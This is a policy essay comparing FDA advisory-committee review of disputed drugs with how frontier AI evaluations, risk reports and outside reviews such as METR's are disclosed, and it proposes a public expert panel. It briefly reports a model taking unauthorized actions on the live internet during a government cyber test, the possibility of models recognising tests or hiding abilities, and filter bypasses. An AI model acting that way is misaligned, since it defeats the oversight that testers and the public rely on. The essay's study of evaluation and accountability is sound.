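Zusduri is a form of the chemotherapy drug mitomycin that doctors put directly into the bladder to treat a slow-growing cancer that tends to come back. In its main trial, tumors disappeared within three months in 78% of patients. The trial had no comparison group, so FDA staff told the committee they could not judge how much the drug had delayed the cancer's return. The committee voted five to four against it in May 2025. The FDA approved it three weeks later, citing the response rate and how long the responses lasted.

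A one-vote margin is weak advice in either direction, and the meeting had other problems. An FDA insider told BioSpace that the session, which covered four applications, was in "absolute chaos." A hiring freeze had stopped the agency from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases under review.

The FDA only partly disagreed with its committee on Blenrep, GSK's multiple myeloma drug. GSK wanted to sell the drug in two combinations. FDA staff were concerned that most patients had developed eye problems and that GSK had not found the best dose. In July 2025 the committee voted five to three against one combination and seven to one against the other. In October the FDA approved only the first, for a narrower group of patients than GSK had asked for and with mandatory eye monitoring. GSK's trial of that combination had shown longer survival, which gave the agency a strong reason to accept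 the eye damage. Jefferies counted the case as one approval against the committee's advice.

### Eteplirsen: a dispute on the record

In 2016 the FDA approved its first drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, eteplirsen, against the advice of its committee and its own reviewers. The drug, from Sarepta Therapeutics, helps some patients make a shortened form of dystrophin, the muscle protein they lack. Its main trial had 12 boys, all of whom took the drug after a short placebo phase. Sarepta compared their walking ability with that of untreated boys from other records.

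FDA staff argued in their briefing document that this comparison was unreliable, partly because a boy's score on a walking test depends on how hard he tries. They also thought the drug had produced very little dystrophin. In April 2016 the committee voted seven to three, with three abstentions, that Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective. It also voted seven to six against finding that the dystrophin results were reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

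That second question was about accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on an early sign of benefit while the company runs a further trial to confirm it. After the meeting, the FDA obtained muscle samples from 12 more patients, whose average dystrophin level had risen from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug center, decided this was enough. Ellis Unger, who headed the office that had reviewed the drug, appealed to Commissioner Robert Califf, who let Woodcock's decision stand.

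The FDA published the memos from this dispute when it approved the drug in September, so outsiders could read both Woodcock's reasons and Unger's objections. But the committee never voted on the new samples. The European Medicines Agency refused the drug in 2018.

### Aducanumab: approval on different grounds

Woodcock at least based the eteplirsen approval on a question the committee had discussed, whereas the FDA approved aducanumab on grounds it had not put to a vote.

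Biogen tested this Alzheimer's drug in two trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis predicted failure. In a later analysis with more data, patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but did slightly worse than the placebo group in the other.

The FDA and Biogen presented the evidence in a combined briefing document. The agency's clinical reviewers largely accepted Biogen's argument that the successful trial was persuasive and that the company could explain why the other failed. Tristan Massie, an FDA statistician, disagreed, and his review appeared as an appendix, after a long main text in which the agency and the company mostly agreed.

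On November 6, 2020, the committee considered whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, given the results of the other trial. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. One member voted yes on a narrower question about the successful trial alone.

On June 7, 2021, the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval because it removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency argued that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease. At the November meeting, FDA officials had said they were not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of effectiveness, so the committee had not advised on that argument. The FDA published its reasons but did not reconvene the committee to review them.

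Three committee members, including Aaron Kesselheim, resigned within days. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers most older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. That December, the staff of two House committees reported that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities." They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a single year, criticized the agency for failing to keep proper records of them, and objected to how closely the two sides had worked on the briefing document. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024.

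The approval damaged the FDA's reputation, partly because it went against the committee's vote and partly because of the agency's close contact with Biogen, the drug's price and the late change in the grounds for approval. The decision would have been easier to defend if it had rested on a different reading of the evidence the committee debated.

### RP1: following the committee, overruling the staff

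In August 2026 the FDA sided with its committee against its own reviewers on RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, now sold as Tudriqev. RP1 is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into tumors. Patients also receive nivolumab, an established drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, even though their disease has already worsened on a drug of that kind.

#### The staff's case

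Replimune's IGNYTE trial had 140 patients and no comparison group. The company reported that tumors shrank substantially or disappeared in 33.6% of patients and that half of these responses lasted at least 24.8 months. The FDA raised three main objections in its briefing document.

First, every patient in IGNYTE received both treatments. Some might have responded to nivolumab alone, and there is no reliable estimate of how many. FDA staff had recommended a randomized trial for this reason in March 2021, but in September 2024 the agency told Replimune that it did not object to an application based mainly on IGNYTE.

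The second objection was about how the company measured responses. A virus can shrink the tumor it is injected into without affecting the rest of the disease, so the important evidence comes from uninjected tumors. In 53% of responders, doctors had injected all the tumors that counted toward the result, or there had been no measurable tumors at the start. Doctors also cut out or sampled tumors during the trial, re-injected some that had grown, and sometimes used laboratory findings to reclassify a patient as a responder.

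Third, Replimune offered three-year survival data, but staff could not tell whether patients had lived longer because of the treatment or because their disease was less aggressive to begin with.

Carey reports in *Replimune’s rollercoaster* that Replimune's shares fell about 38% when the documents came out. The FDA had already rejected the application twice, in July 2025 and April 2026.

#### The vote

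On July 30 the FDA asked the committee, "Are the efficacy results from IGNYTE evaluable and clinically meaningful?" Ten members voted yes and three voted no.

The question combined two issues and left out the one the staff's case depended on, which was whether RP1, rather than nivolumab, had produced the results. A member could believe the results were meaningful without attributing them to RP1. The question also omitted substantial evidence of effectiveness, the legal standard that the FDA had included in its question about deramiocel to the same committee a day earlier. The ten votes showed clear support, but they did not contradict the staff's legal conclusion.

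Members on both sides agreed that the trial had flaws. Friends of Cancer Research's *Insights from the July 30 Cellular, Tissue and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee* (2026) reports that those in favor were swayed by patients' lack of options, a plausible sign that the treatment worked, and a randomized trial already in progress. Hussein Tawbi, a melanoma specialist, said tumors had shrunk, "both the injected ones and the non-injected ones." Opponents thought the company's methods made the results unreliable and worried about exposing patients to risk without a clear benefit.

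#### The reviewers' answer

In *BLA Second Resubmission Clinical Review*, a memo written after the meeting, the clinical reviewers Barnett and Lee (2026) replied to the committee's main arguments and still recommended a third rejection. Some members had relied on three-year data on how long responses lasted, but Replimune had presented those data without including them in its application, so nobody at the FDA had verified them. Of the 23 patients whose tumors had reportedly disappeared, at least 21 were affected by one of the measurement problems. Replimune had also designed its comparison of injected and uninjected tumors after seeing the main results.

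Barnett and Lee agreed that patients badly needed new treatments. They suggested giving these patients RP1 through an expanded access program while the company carried out an early analysis of the randomized trial.

Their superiors disagreed. Asha Das, who headed the office responsible for clinical evaluation of biologics, and her deputy recommended accelerated approval. The agency's cancer center, under Angelo de Claro, did too. Fierce Pharma's *FDA files reveal lingering concerns, contrasting views behind Replimune melanoma nod* quotes both memos. Das and her deputy wrote that even the most conservative estimate of the effect was "a clinically meaningful advance over available alternatives." De Claro's team acknowledged problems with the trial's design, conduct and data, but noted that some patients were willing to accept substantial uncertainty.

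The FDA approved RP1 on August 6, four days after its deadline. Rao thought the committee and the patients who testified had persuaded the agency.

#### One result, three response rates

The response rate in the approval was higher than the one FDA staff had shown the committee a week earlier.

| Source of the figure | Patients who responded | Patients counted | Response rate | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
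| Replimune | 47 | 140 | 33.6% | 24.8 months |
| FDA staff, at the meeting | 22 | 140 | 15.7% | 14.1 months |
| FDA, at approval | 22 | 91 | 24.2% | 14.1 months |

The last two rows appear to describe the same 22 people. Staff first calculated the rate among all 140 patients, which gave 15.7%. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Liang, 2026), the FDA's official account of the decision, gives 24.2%, the rate among only the 91 patients who had at least one uninjected tumor. That is defensible, because the others could not have shown an effect on uninjected tumors. But a doctor who sees only the 24.2% would not know that the reviewers thought even 15.7% might be too high.

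The official account is also inconsistent about how strong the evidence is. Liang records that the primary clinical review team opposed approval and that the office recommended approval "with full acknowledgment of the remaining uncertainties." Later, the same document states that the rate and duration of responses establish the treatment's effectiveness. Yet the FDA ordered Replimune to complete a randomized trial, which it would need less if effectiveness were already established.

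That trial will compare RP1 plus nivolumab with a treatment chosen by each patient's doctor in about 400 people. The FDA expects it to end in September 2030. It enrolls only patients whose cancer has worsened on two kinds of immune drug, but the approval also covers people who have tried just one. Even a clear success would therefore leave some doubt about patients in that second group.

#### Earlier interventions

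Senior officials may have intervened against RP1 as well as for it. Anonymous officials cited in BioSpace's *Top FDA cancer regulator intervened to reject Replimmune's melanoma drug* said that Richard Pazdur, then head of the cancer center, was behind the first rejection. Pharmaphorum's *FDA hands another rejection to Replimune's melanoma therapy* reported Replimune's claim that the first review team had considered RP1 approvable before the agency's leaders overruled the team. The FDA assigned a new team to the second review to guard against bias.

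Nobody outside the agency can confirm those accounts of 2025. The 2026 disagreement is much better documented because the FDA released the memos after it approved the drug. Yet all the studies of votes would count RP1 as an agreement, since the committee voted yes and the FDA approved the product. Agreement rates measure how often the agency follows its advisers, so they miss disputes within the agency.

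### What the FDA has to explain

The FDA has no general duty to tell the public why it went against a committee. Under a 1997 amendment to the drug law, the responsible official must review a panel's recommendations within 90 days and notify the "affected persons" of the decision, or explain why there isn't one yet. The official must also document the reasons for the final decision.

When the FDA approves a new drug, the review documents it posts must include an explanation if a senior official disagrees with the staff reviewers' conclusions, so the public can compare Das's reasoning with Barnett and Lee's. No equivalent rule covers disagreement with the committee, and the posting rule doesn't apply if the FDA turns the drug down.

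The FDA can meet its duty to explain internal disagreements only if officials document them. In June 2026 an acting head of the drug center chose to put one dispute on record by releasing a memo about Tzield, a diabetes drug. According to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026), the memo described how his predecessor had repeatedly overruled career scientists to block an approval without documenting the evidence for her decisions.

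Daval and colleagues want the FDA to define the role of its committees more clearly and publicly. Several people at the agency's 2024 listening session went further and asked it to publish its reasons when it disagrees with a vote. Publishing them would add little work, because Daval and colleagues found 36 disagreements over twelve years, about three a year, and the FDA already writes internal memos on each decision.

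The harder problem is deciding what counts as a disagreement. The FDA could argue that it followed the committee on half of Blenrep, or that it approved aducanumab on grounds the committee had not considered. Requiring the FDA to respond to every vote would avoid that argument. The response could be short when the agency agrees. When the agency disagrees, the response should address the members' stated reasons, as Barnett and Lee did in about a page, and be published with the decision, including for rejections. Protecting trade secrets is a weak justification for omitting the reasons, because the committee has usually already discussed the important evidence in public.

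A written response would not have been enough for aducanumab, because the FDA changed the basis for approval after the committee met, and experts could not challenge the new argument before patients could get the drug. The agency should reconvene a committee when it plans to rely on a major argument or body of data that members did not see. This would delay some good drugs, but the delay need not be long, since the two Relyvrio meetings were less than six months apart. The FDA could also make an exception when new trial results are clear.

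### Does publicity make overruling costlier?

Publishing the briefing package gives critics the material to challenge a decision as soon as the FDA makes it. Massie's dissent was public seven months before aducanumab's approval. Without it, the committee members who resigned could still have complained, but the FDA could more easily have described the dispute as between its own experts and a panel that had spent a day on the subject.

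The risk of public criticism does not always change the decision. FDA leaders approved eteplirsen and aducanumab knowing that the public could read the case against both drugs. The agency can also be criticized for rejecting a drug. The staff's document on RP1 was damaging to Replimune, but a strong vote and moving testimony in favor at the public meeting made a third rejection harder to defend.

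The statistics do not help much either. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to go against a committee that was divided. Officials may fear the embarrassment of defying a unanimous panel, but divided votes may also reflect closer evidence. The researchers found no link between media coverage and disagreement. If publicity strongly deterred the FDA, it might disagree less often after heavily covered meetings, but reporters also tend to choose drugs that people are already arguing about.

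The FDA also bears this burden only when it holds a meeting. An official who expects an awkward vote can skip the committee, and the explanation the law then requires can be very brief. When the FDA approved the biologic Trutakna without a meeting, it explained why in one sentence of the approval letter, saying that the application raised no unexpected safety or effectiveness issues for a product of its class and no controversial issues that would benefit from a committee's discussion.

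## What is disclosed about frontier AI evaluations, and who reviews them

No US law requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it releases an AI model. The developers of the most capable models still run frontier AI evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. Testers might check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it tries to get around the people supervising it. Developers largely decide how much the public learns about the results.

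Before an advisory committee meets, the FDA publishes its critique beside the company's case. Outside experts then debate both in public and usually vote before the agency decides. No arrangement for frontier AI has all of these features. The best-documented arrangements involve Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it has repeatedly let an outside reviewer compare its private account of the risks with its public one.

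### What a system card contains

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. The card's executive summary covers the model's abilities, its cybersecurity results, outside testing, and the risk that it will act against its developer's intentions.

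The system card's closest FDA counterpart is the sponsor's briefing document. But no regulator's document accompanies the card, and developers usually publish it when they release the model, so readers can't comment before the release decision.

Anthropic also leaves out how it builds its models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the previous versions. Drug companies also keep their manufacturing processes out of briefing packages, but FDA reviewers have the whole dossier. Readers of a system card can't assume that any regulator has seen equivalent information about the model.

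Outsiders can make up for some of this by running new tests on a model once it is on sale, whereas nobody can repeat a clinical trial from a briefing package. But those tests come after release, and most outsiders can test the model only with its public safeguards switched on.

### An outside test inside the card

Some system cards include a section by an independent evaluator. The most prominent evaluator is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its September release. In one, the model had to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a limited budget.

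METR wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. If AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR did not examine whether the model had good or bad intentions, or whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety policy.

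The evaluators had access to the model for 10 business days and were not paid. They drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and they approved the final text for the system card. An FDA sponsor has much less influence over its reviewers, since it cannot change the wording of their document.

### Risk reports

A system card describes the models a company is releasing, but its employees may already be using a more capable one. Anthropic therefore also publishes a risk report every few months that covers its models together, including some it has not released. The report published on August 14, 2026 covered the period up to July 15.

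Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment, the problem of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, into eight numbered claims, which makes it easier for critics to identify the step they reject. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists limitations, such as the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes, which would make their behavior in tests a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere. It also had Claude review the assessment.

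The report contained some information unflattering to Anthropic. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." It also disclosed a serious failure in its protections against biological weapons (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). For eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build such a weapon did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic, had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

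Anthropic later used another Claude model to check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

A company would prefer to keep this kind of information private, so voluntary disclosure can be more than advertising. But Anthropic ended the gap in April and did not tell the public until August. It also ran the investigation itself and chose how to describe it.

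### What METR saw that the public could not

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents since October 2025. For the first review, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts, asked for more evidence, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR again worked from an unredacted version. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

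The next review, in May, was harsher. METR (2026) assessed the argument in Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. The reviewers thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and they found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." They agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, they would probably have disagreed.

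An FDA statistician might write something similar about a drug that seemed to work but whose sponsor had analyzed the trial badly. The reviewers expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the criticism.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report, but it did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave non-public evidence out of the February report.

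Two reviews of the August report followed in the fall. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

The latest review is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026). The reviewers read the private version of the August report and saw extensive internal data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

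According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on how much AI had sped up the company's research. Publicly, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

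The public wording was not false, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public version would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was, and nobody outside the company would have known this if a reviewer had not read both versions.

### When the evidence is redacted

METR published a longer study with its November review. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and interviews with researchers. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

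METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic told them that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

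Anthropic's reason for secrecy is stronger than the usual commercial one. A drug company's rival might use a leaked process to make a cheaper copy, while a rival AI developer might use leaked research methods to build a dangerous model sooner, so secrecy could protect the public as well as the company. But the same reason applies to nearly everything that would help outsiders judge how fast AI is progressing, and secrecy also suits the company's business.

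The more important difference is that Anthropic made the final decision about its own secrets, whereas in the FDA system the agency, not the sponsor, makes the final decision about redactions in a briefing package unless a court intervenes. METR could only tell readers that Anthropic had made that decision and whether the findings depended on the missing evidence.

That was still an improvement on the pilot METR had run earlier in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any of the four could have withdrawn without the public knowing. The companies could also redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

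Commentators disagree about whether a heavily redacted review is good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the study at all, and also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment." Companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A drug reviewer can compare a trial with its statistical analysis plan and a legal standard of effectiveness, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what would count as evidence, which makes it more important for other experts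 to see the reasoning.

### Who chooses the reviewer

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access," and METR will publish the results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

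These criteria resemble the FDA's conflict-of-interest rules, except that the company under review applies them, whereas a drug sponsor doesn't choose the FDA's reviewers or the committee's members. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do some of this, since it is authorized to request an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August edition, and thought it should at least do so next time.

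Money is probably a smaller problem for METR than access. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, reports commitments of about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. AI companies also let METR use their models for free. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to see anything has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. The severe review in May suggests that METR had not become too gentle, and Anthropic then gave it more access, which is a good sign about both organizations. Another company might not react the same way.

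Reviewers who hold secrets also need good security. METR disclosed two incidents from 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

### Government testers

The UK government's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested some models before release, by agreement with developers. In November 2024 they published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after the model came out. The report gave outsiders a government account of the model's abilities, separate from the developer's, but it came too late for anyone to comment on it before the release.

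Government testers can examine versions of a model that the public never gets. In one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without its cyber safeguards so they could measure its full abilities. The institute reported the incident on August 4, 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes it and the changes the company made afterward. An outsider testing the public version might never have seen this behavior.

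A US executive order expanded government access in June 2026 by calling for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

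Under the framework, as in an FDA review, officials see the product before customers do. But The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework worked. The public therefore has no official critique to compare with a developer's system card and can't judge how thorough the testing is.

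FACA is unlikely to help, because it covers committees of outsiders and not an agency's own testers. It would ordinarily apply if officials asked a standing group of outside experts to advise them on a model. Someone could file a FOIA request, but the government would probably withhold much of what companies had submitted because it is confidential commercial information.

### The EU's scientific panel

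The European Union has created an official panel of experts on general-purpose AI, a category that includes frontier models. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for a "scientific panel of independent experts," whom the European Commission chooses for their up-to-date scientific or technical knowledge. Members must be independent of every AI provider, take instructions from no one, and keep the information they receive confidential. In 2025 the Commission advertised for 60 members to serve renewable two-year terms.

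The Act also requires each member to make a public declaration of interests. In this respect, the EU panel is more open than an FDA committee, whose members fill in a confidential form.

The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert" in Article 90. Members can send one to the Commission's AI Office if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the Act's test for systemic risk, which brings stricter duties for its provider. The alert must give the facts and the members' reasons. The Commission can then investigate, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model, but it doesn't have to.

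The EU panel can raise a concern even if an AI Office official declines to call a meeting. FDA advisers cannot, because they discuss only what the agency brings to them.

The panel advises the Commission, but the Act does not require the panel to meet in public, publish its alerts or show how members voted. An alert could therefore lead to strong action without the public reading the experts' reasoning. Developers also do not have to wait for the panel's opinion before releasing a model.

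The panel may also have trouble finding independent members who know enough. There are few evaluators, and the same organizations take part in several arrangements. METR, for instance, works with the UK institute, provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, and receives model access from companies. The FDA has the same difficulty finding independent experts on rare diseases.

### The FDA's own AI committee

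The FDA already has public expert review of AI under FACA. It created its Digital Health Advisory Committee in 2023 to advise on subjects such as AI, virtual reality and wearable devices. The committee held its first meeting on November 20 and 21, 2024, about medical devices that use generative AI. Members discussed what the FDA should ask for before such a device goes on sale and how to monitor it afterward, since it may give different answers to the same question.

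On November 6, 2025, the committee considered generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA asked members to think about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would provide therapy to adults with depression. They then discussed how the risks would change in other circumstances, for example if people could use it without a prescription.

The agency published background papers and discussion questions for these meetings, and members of the public could speak. The committee did not vote at either meeting. Neither meeting concerned a particular company's application, so there was no sponsor's document to compare with the FDA's paper. Tidmarsh, the former head of the drug center, wanted drug committees to work in much the same way.

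The meetings show that outside experts can discuss generative AI in public without a company revealing its secrets, but they were an easy test. A hypothetical chatbot has no confidential training data, and a discussion of therapy is much less likely than one about biological weapons to reveal information that could help someone cause harm. The committee also advises only on medical devices. A general-purpose model is not normally a device unless its developer intends it for medical use, so most frontier AI evaluations fall outside the committee's scope.

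### Which parts of a public review exist

The table compares these arrangements with an FDA meeting on a drug. For the drug, "before release" means before approval.

| Arrangement | Regulator's critique beside the company's case? | Public before release? | Outside experts debate in public? | Do they vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| System card | No, though some include an outside evaluator's summary | Usually published at release | No | No |
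| METR's reviews of risk reports | No, but METR publishes its own critique | No | No | No |
| UK and US government testing | Sometimes, in a separate report | Not as a rule | No | No |
| US voluntary framework | No | No | No | No |
| EU scientific panel | No | No | No | Not in public |
| Digital Health Advisory Committee | FDA paper only, with no company case | Not about a particular release | Yes | Not in 2024 or 2025 |

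METR's reviews come closest to the document that FDA staff write for a briefing package. The reviewers see material the public can't, explain where they disagree with the company, and publish their conclusions under their own name. But METR has no authority to require a company to submit evidence, overrule a redaction or delay a release.

The largest gap is the lack of public debate about specific frontier models. Outside experts criticize system cards and risk reports on blogs and social media, but nobody brings the developer and its critics together to answer questions in public. In the Relyvrio case, public questioning led to a promise that was not in either side's documents. METR questioned Anthropic in private, and readers see only the answers the company agreed to release.

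Timing is nearly as serious a problem. METR published its two reviews of the August risk report almost ten and twelve weeks after the report. By then, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. An FDA committee's criticism can stop a drug from reaching patients, but these reviews mainly concerned models that the company had begun to replace.

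## Could a public expert panel review frontier AI evaluations?

Most people who call for an "FDA for AI" want a regulator that can keep a dangerous model off the market. They have written much less about advisory committees, which would be easier to copy because a panel can give advice without the power to block a release.

### Proposals that draw on the FDA

The comparison with the FDA became common in 2023. At a Senate hearing that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license powerful models, with independent experts checking whether each one met stated safety thresholds. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reproduces the testimony. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release.

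Of these proposals, the closest to a public panel is in *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization. The paper, which draws on interviews with 20 experts, proposes requiring developers to get a regulator's approval before they release a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products. In uncertain cases, the regulator would consult a committee of independent experts and representatives of consumers, industry and patients. The paper also suggests panels or juries of ordinary citizens.

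The paper overstates the FDA precedent because it says advisory committees decide on approval in novel, high-stakes cases, when they only advise the agency. An AI panel with the power to decide on approval would need a new law, but one that only gave advice could start without it.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organization, gathered former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to discuss whether the United States needs an FDA for AI. Many of them concluded, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute thinks the FDA's methods suit a product with a definite use better than a general-purpose model, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. It suggests using advisory committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act to help with standards and rules and to hear from the communities most at risk, rather than to judge particular models.

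Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell also warned in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying FDA approval would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and its harms are deeply uncertain. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites their work but still recommends "earnest consideration" of approval regulation, after several preparatory steps.

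Two later proposals would each add something a panel lacks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a release gate, at which regulators could eventually authorize a model based on independent tests. If the evidence fell short, they could demand more tests or stronger safeguards, much as the FDA does in a complete response letter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends independent auditors with deep access to companies' private information. The auditors would publish their conclusions but could keep the evidence confidential.

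Critics of licensing, such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, call it a recipe for "technological stagnation." The Ada Lovelace Institute itself accepts that high compliance costs could favor large companies. These objections apply less strongly to an advisory panel because a developer could ignore it, though preparing for a meeting would still take time and money.

### The two documents

A developer's system card and any risk report already contain most of what a sponsor's briefing document would. The missing part is a second document by someone who has seen the private evidence and is free to disagree. The AI Now Institute considers the FDA's own analysis of company data an important check because it sometimes challenges the company's conclusions.

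Reviewers with access to the model could repeat many of the developer's tests in days and add their own, which FDA statisticians can't do with a clinical trial. The reviewers might work for a government institute or an auditing organization. The developer should not have the right to edit or veto their text, as Anthropic did with METR's review of its August risk report.

The FDA cancer center's combined format would work well here. The developer would make each claim, and the reviewers would answer directly below it.

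### A package on biological misuse

In an invented example, a developer called Cedar wants to release a new model and has tested whether it could help someone plan how to make a dangerous virus. Sixty biology graduates each spent two days writing a plan. Thirty could use the internet and the model, with its safeguards switched off, and the other thirty could use only the internet. Specialists then scored the plans from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used the model. Before the test, Cedar announced that it would treat an improvement of 15 points as dangerous.

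The average score was 41 with the model and 33 without it, a difference of 8 points (95% confidence interval −1 to 17). Cedar writes in its document that the model is below the danger threshold. The reviewers reply that the study was too small to show this, because the interval extends past 15. If Cedar had tested 50 people in each group and found the same averages and spread of scores, the upper end would have been just under 15.

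Cedar also tested the filter that will block dangerous requests in the public version. It stopped 970 of 1,000 test requests, and outside testers found two ways around it. The table sorts this material by who should see it.

| Material | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number and background of participants, time allowed, danger threshold and the date Cedar set it | Public | Readers need these to judge the test, and they do not help an attacker |
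| Average scores, their spread and the confidence interval | Public | Outsiders can check the arithmetic |
| The filter's overall success rate | Public | It shows how much the release depends on the filter |
| Scores for each stage of the plan | Members only | They show where the model helps most |
| The exact task and the scoring guide | Members only | A guide to scoring plans is also a guide to writing one |
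| The kinds of request that the filter missed | Members only | An attacker would try these first |
| Training details that could have affected the result | Members only | They are trade secrets, but members may need them to judge the test |
| The model's most dangerous answers and the two ways around the filter | A few government specialists, who write a summary for members | Every additional reader adds risk |
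| Participants' names, customer lists and unrelated training methods | Nobody on the panel | They have no bearing on the question |

The main dispute in this package is about sample size, and the public can follow all of it. The panel would find it harder to argue publicly about whether the specialists scored the plans sensibly, because that argument would depend on the secret guide. Members could still report how many of them had read the guide and thought it measured real danger.

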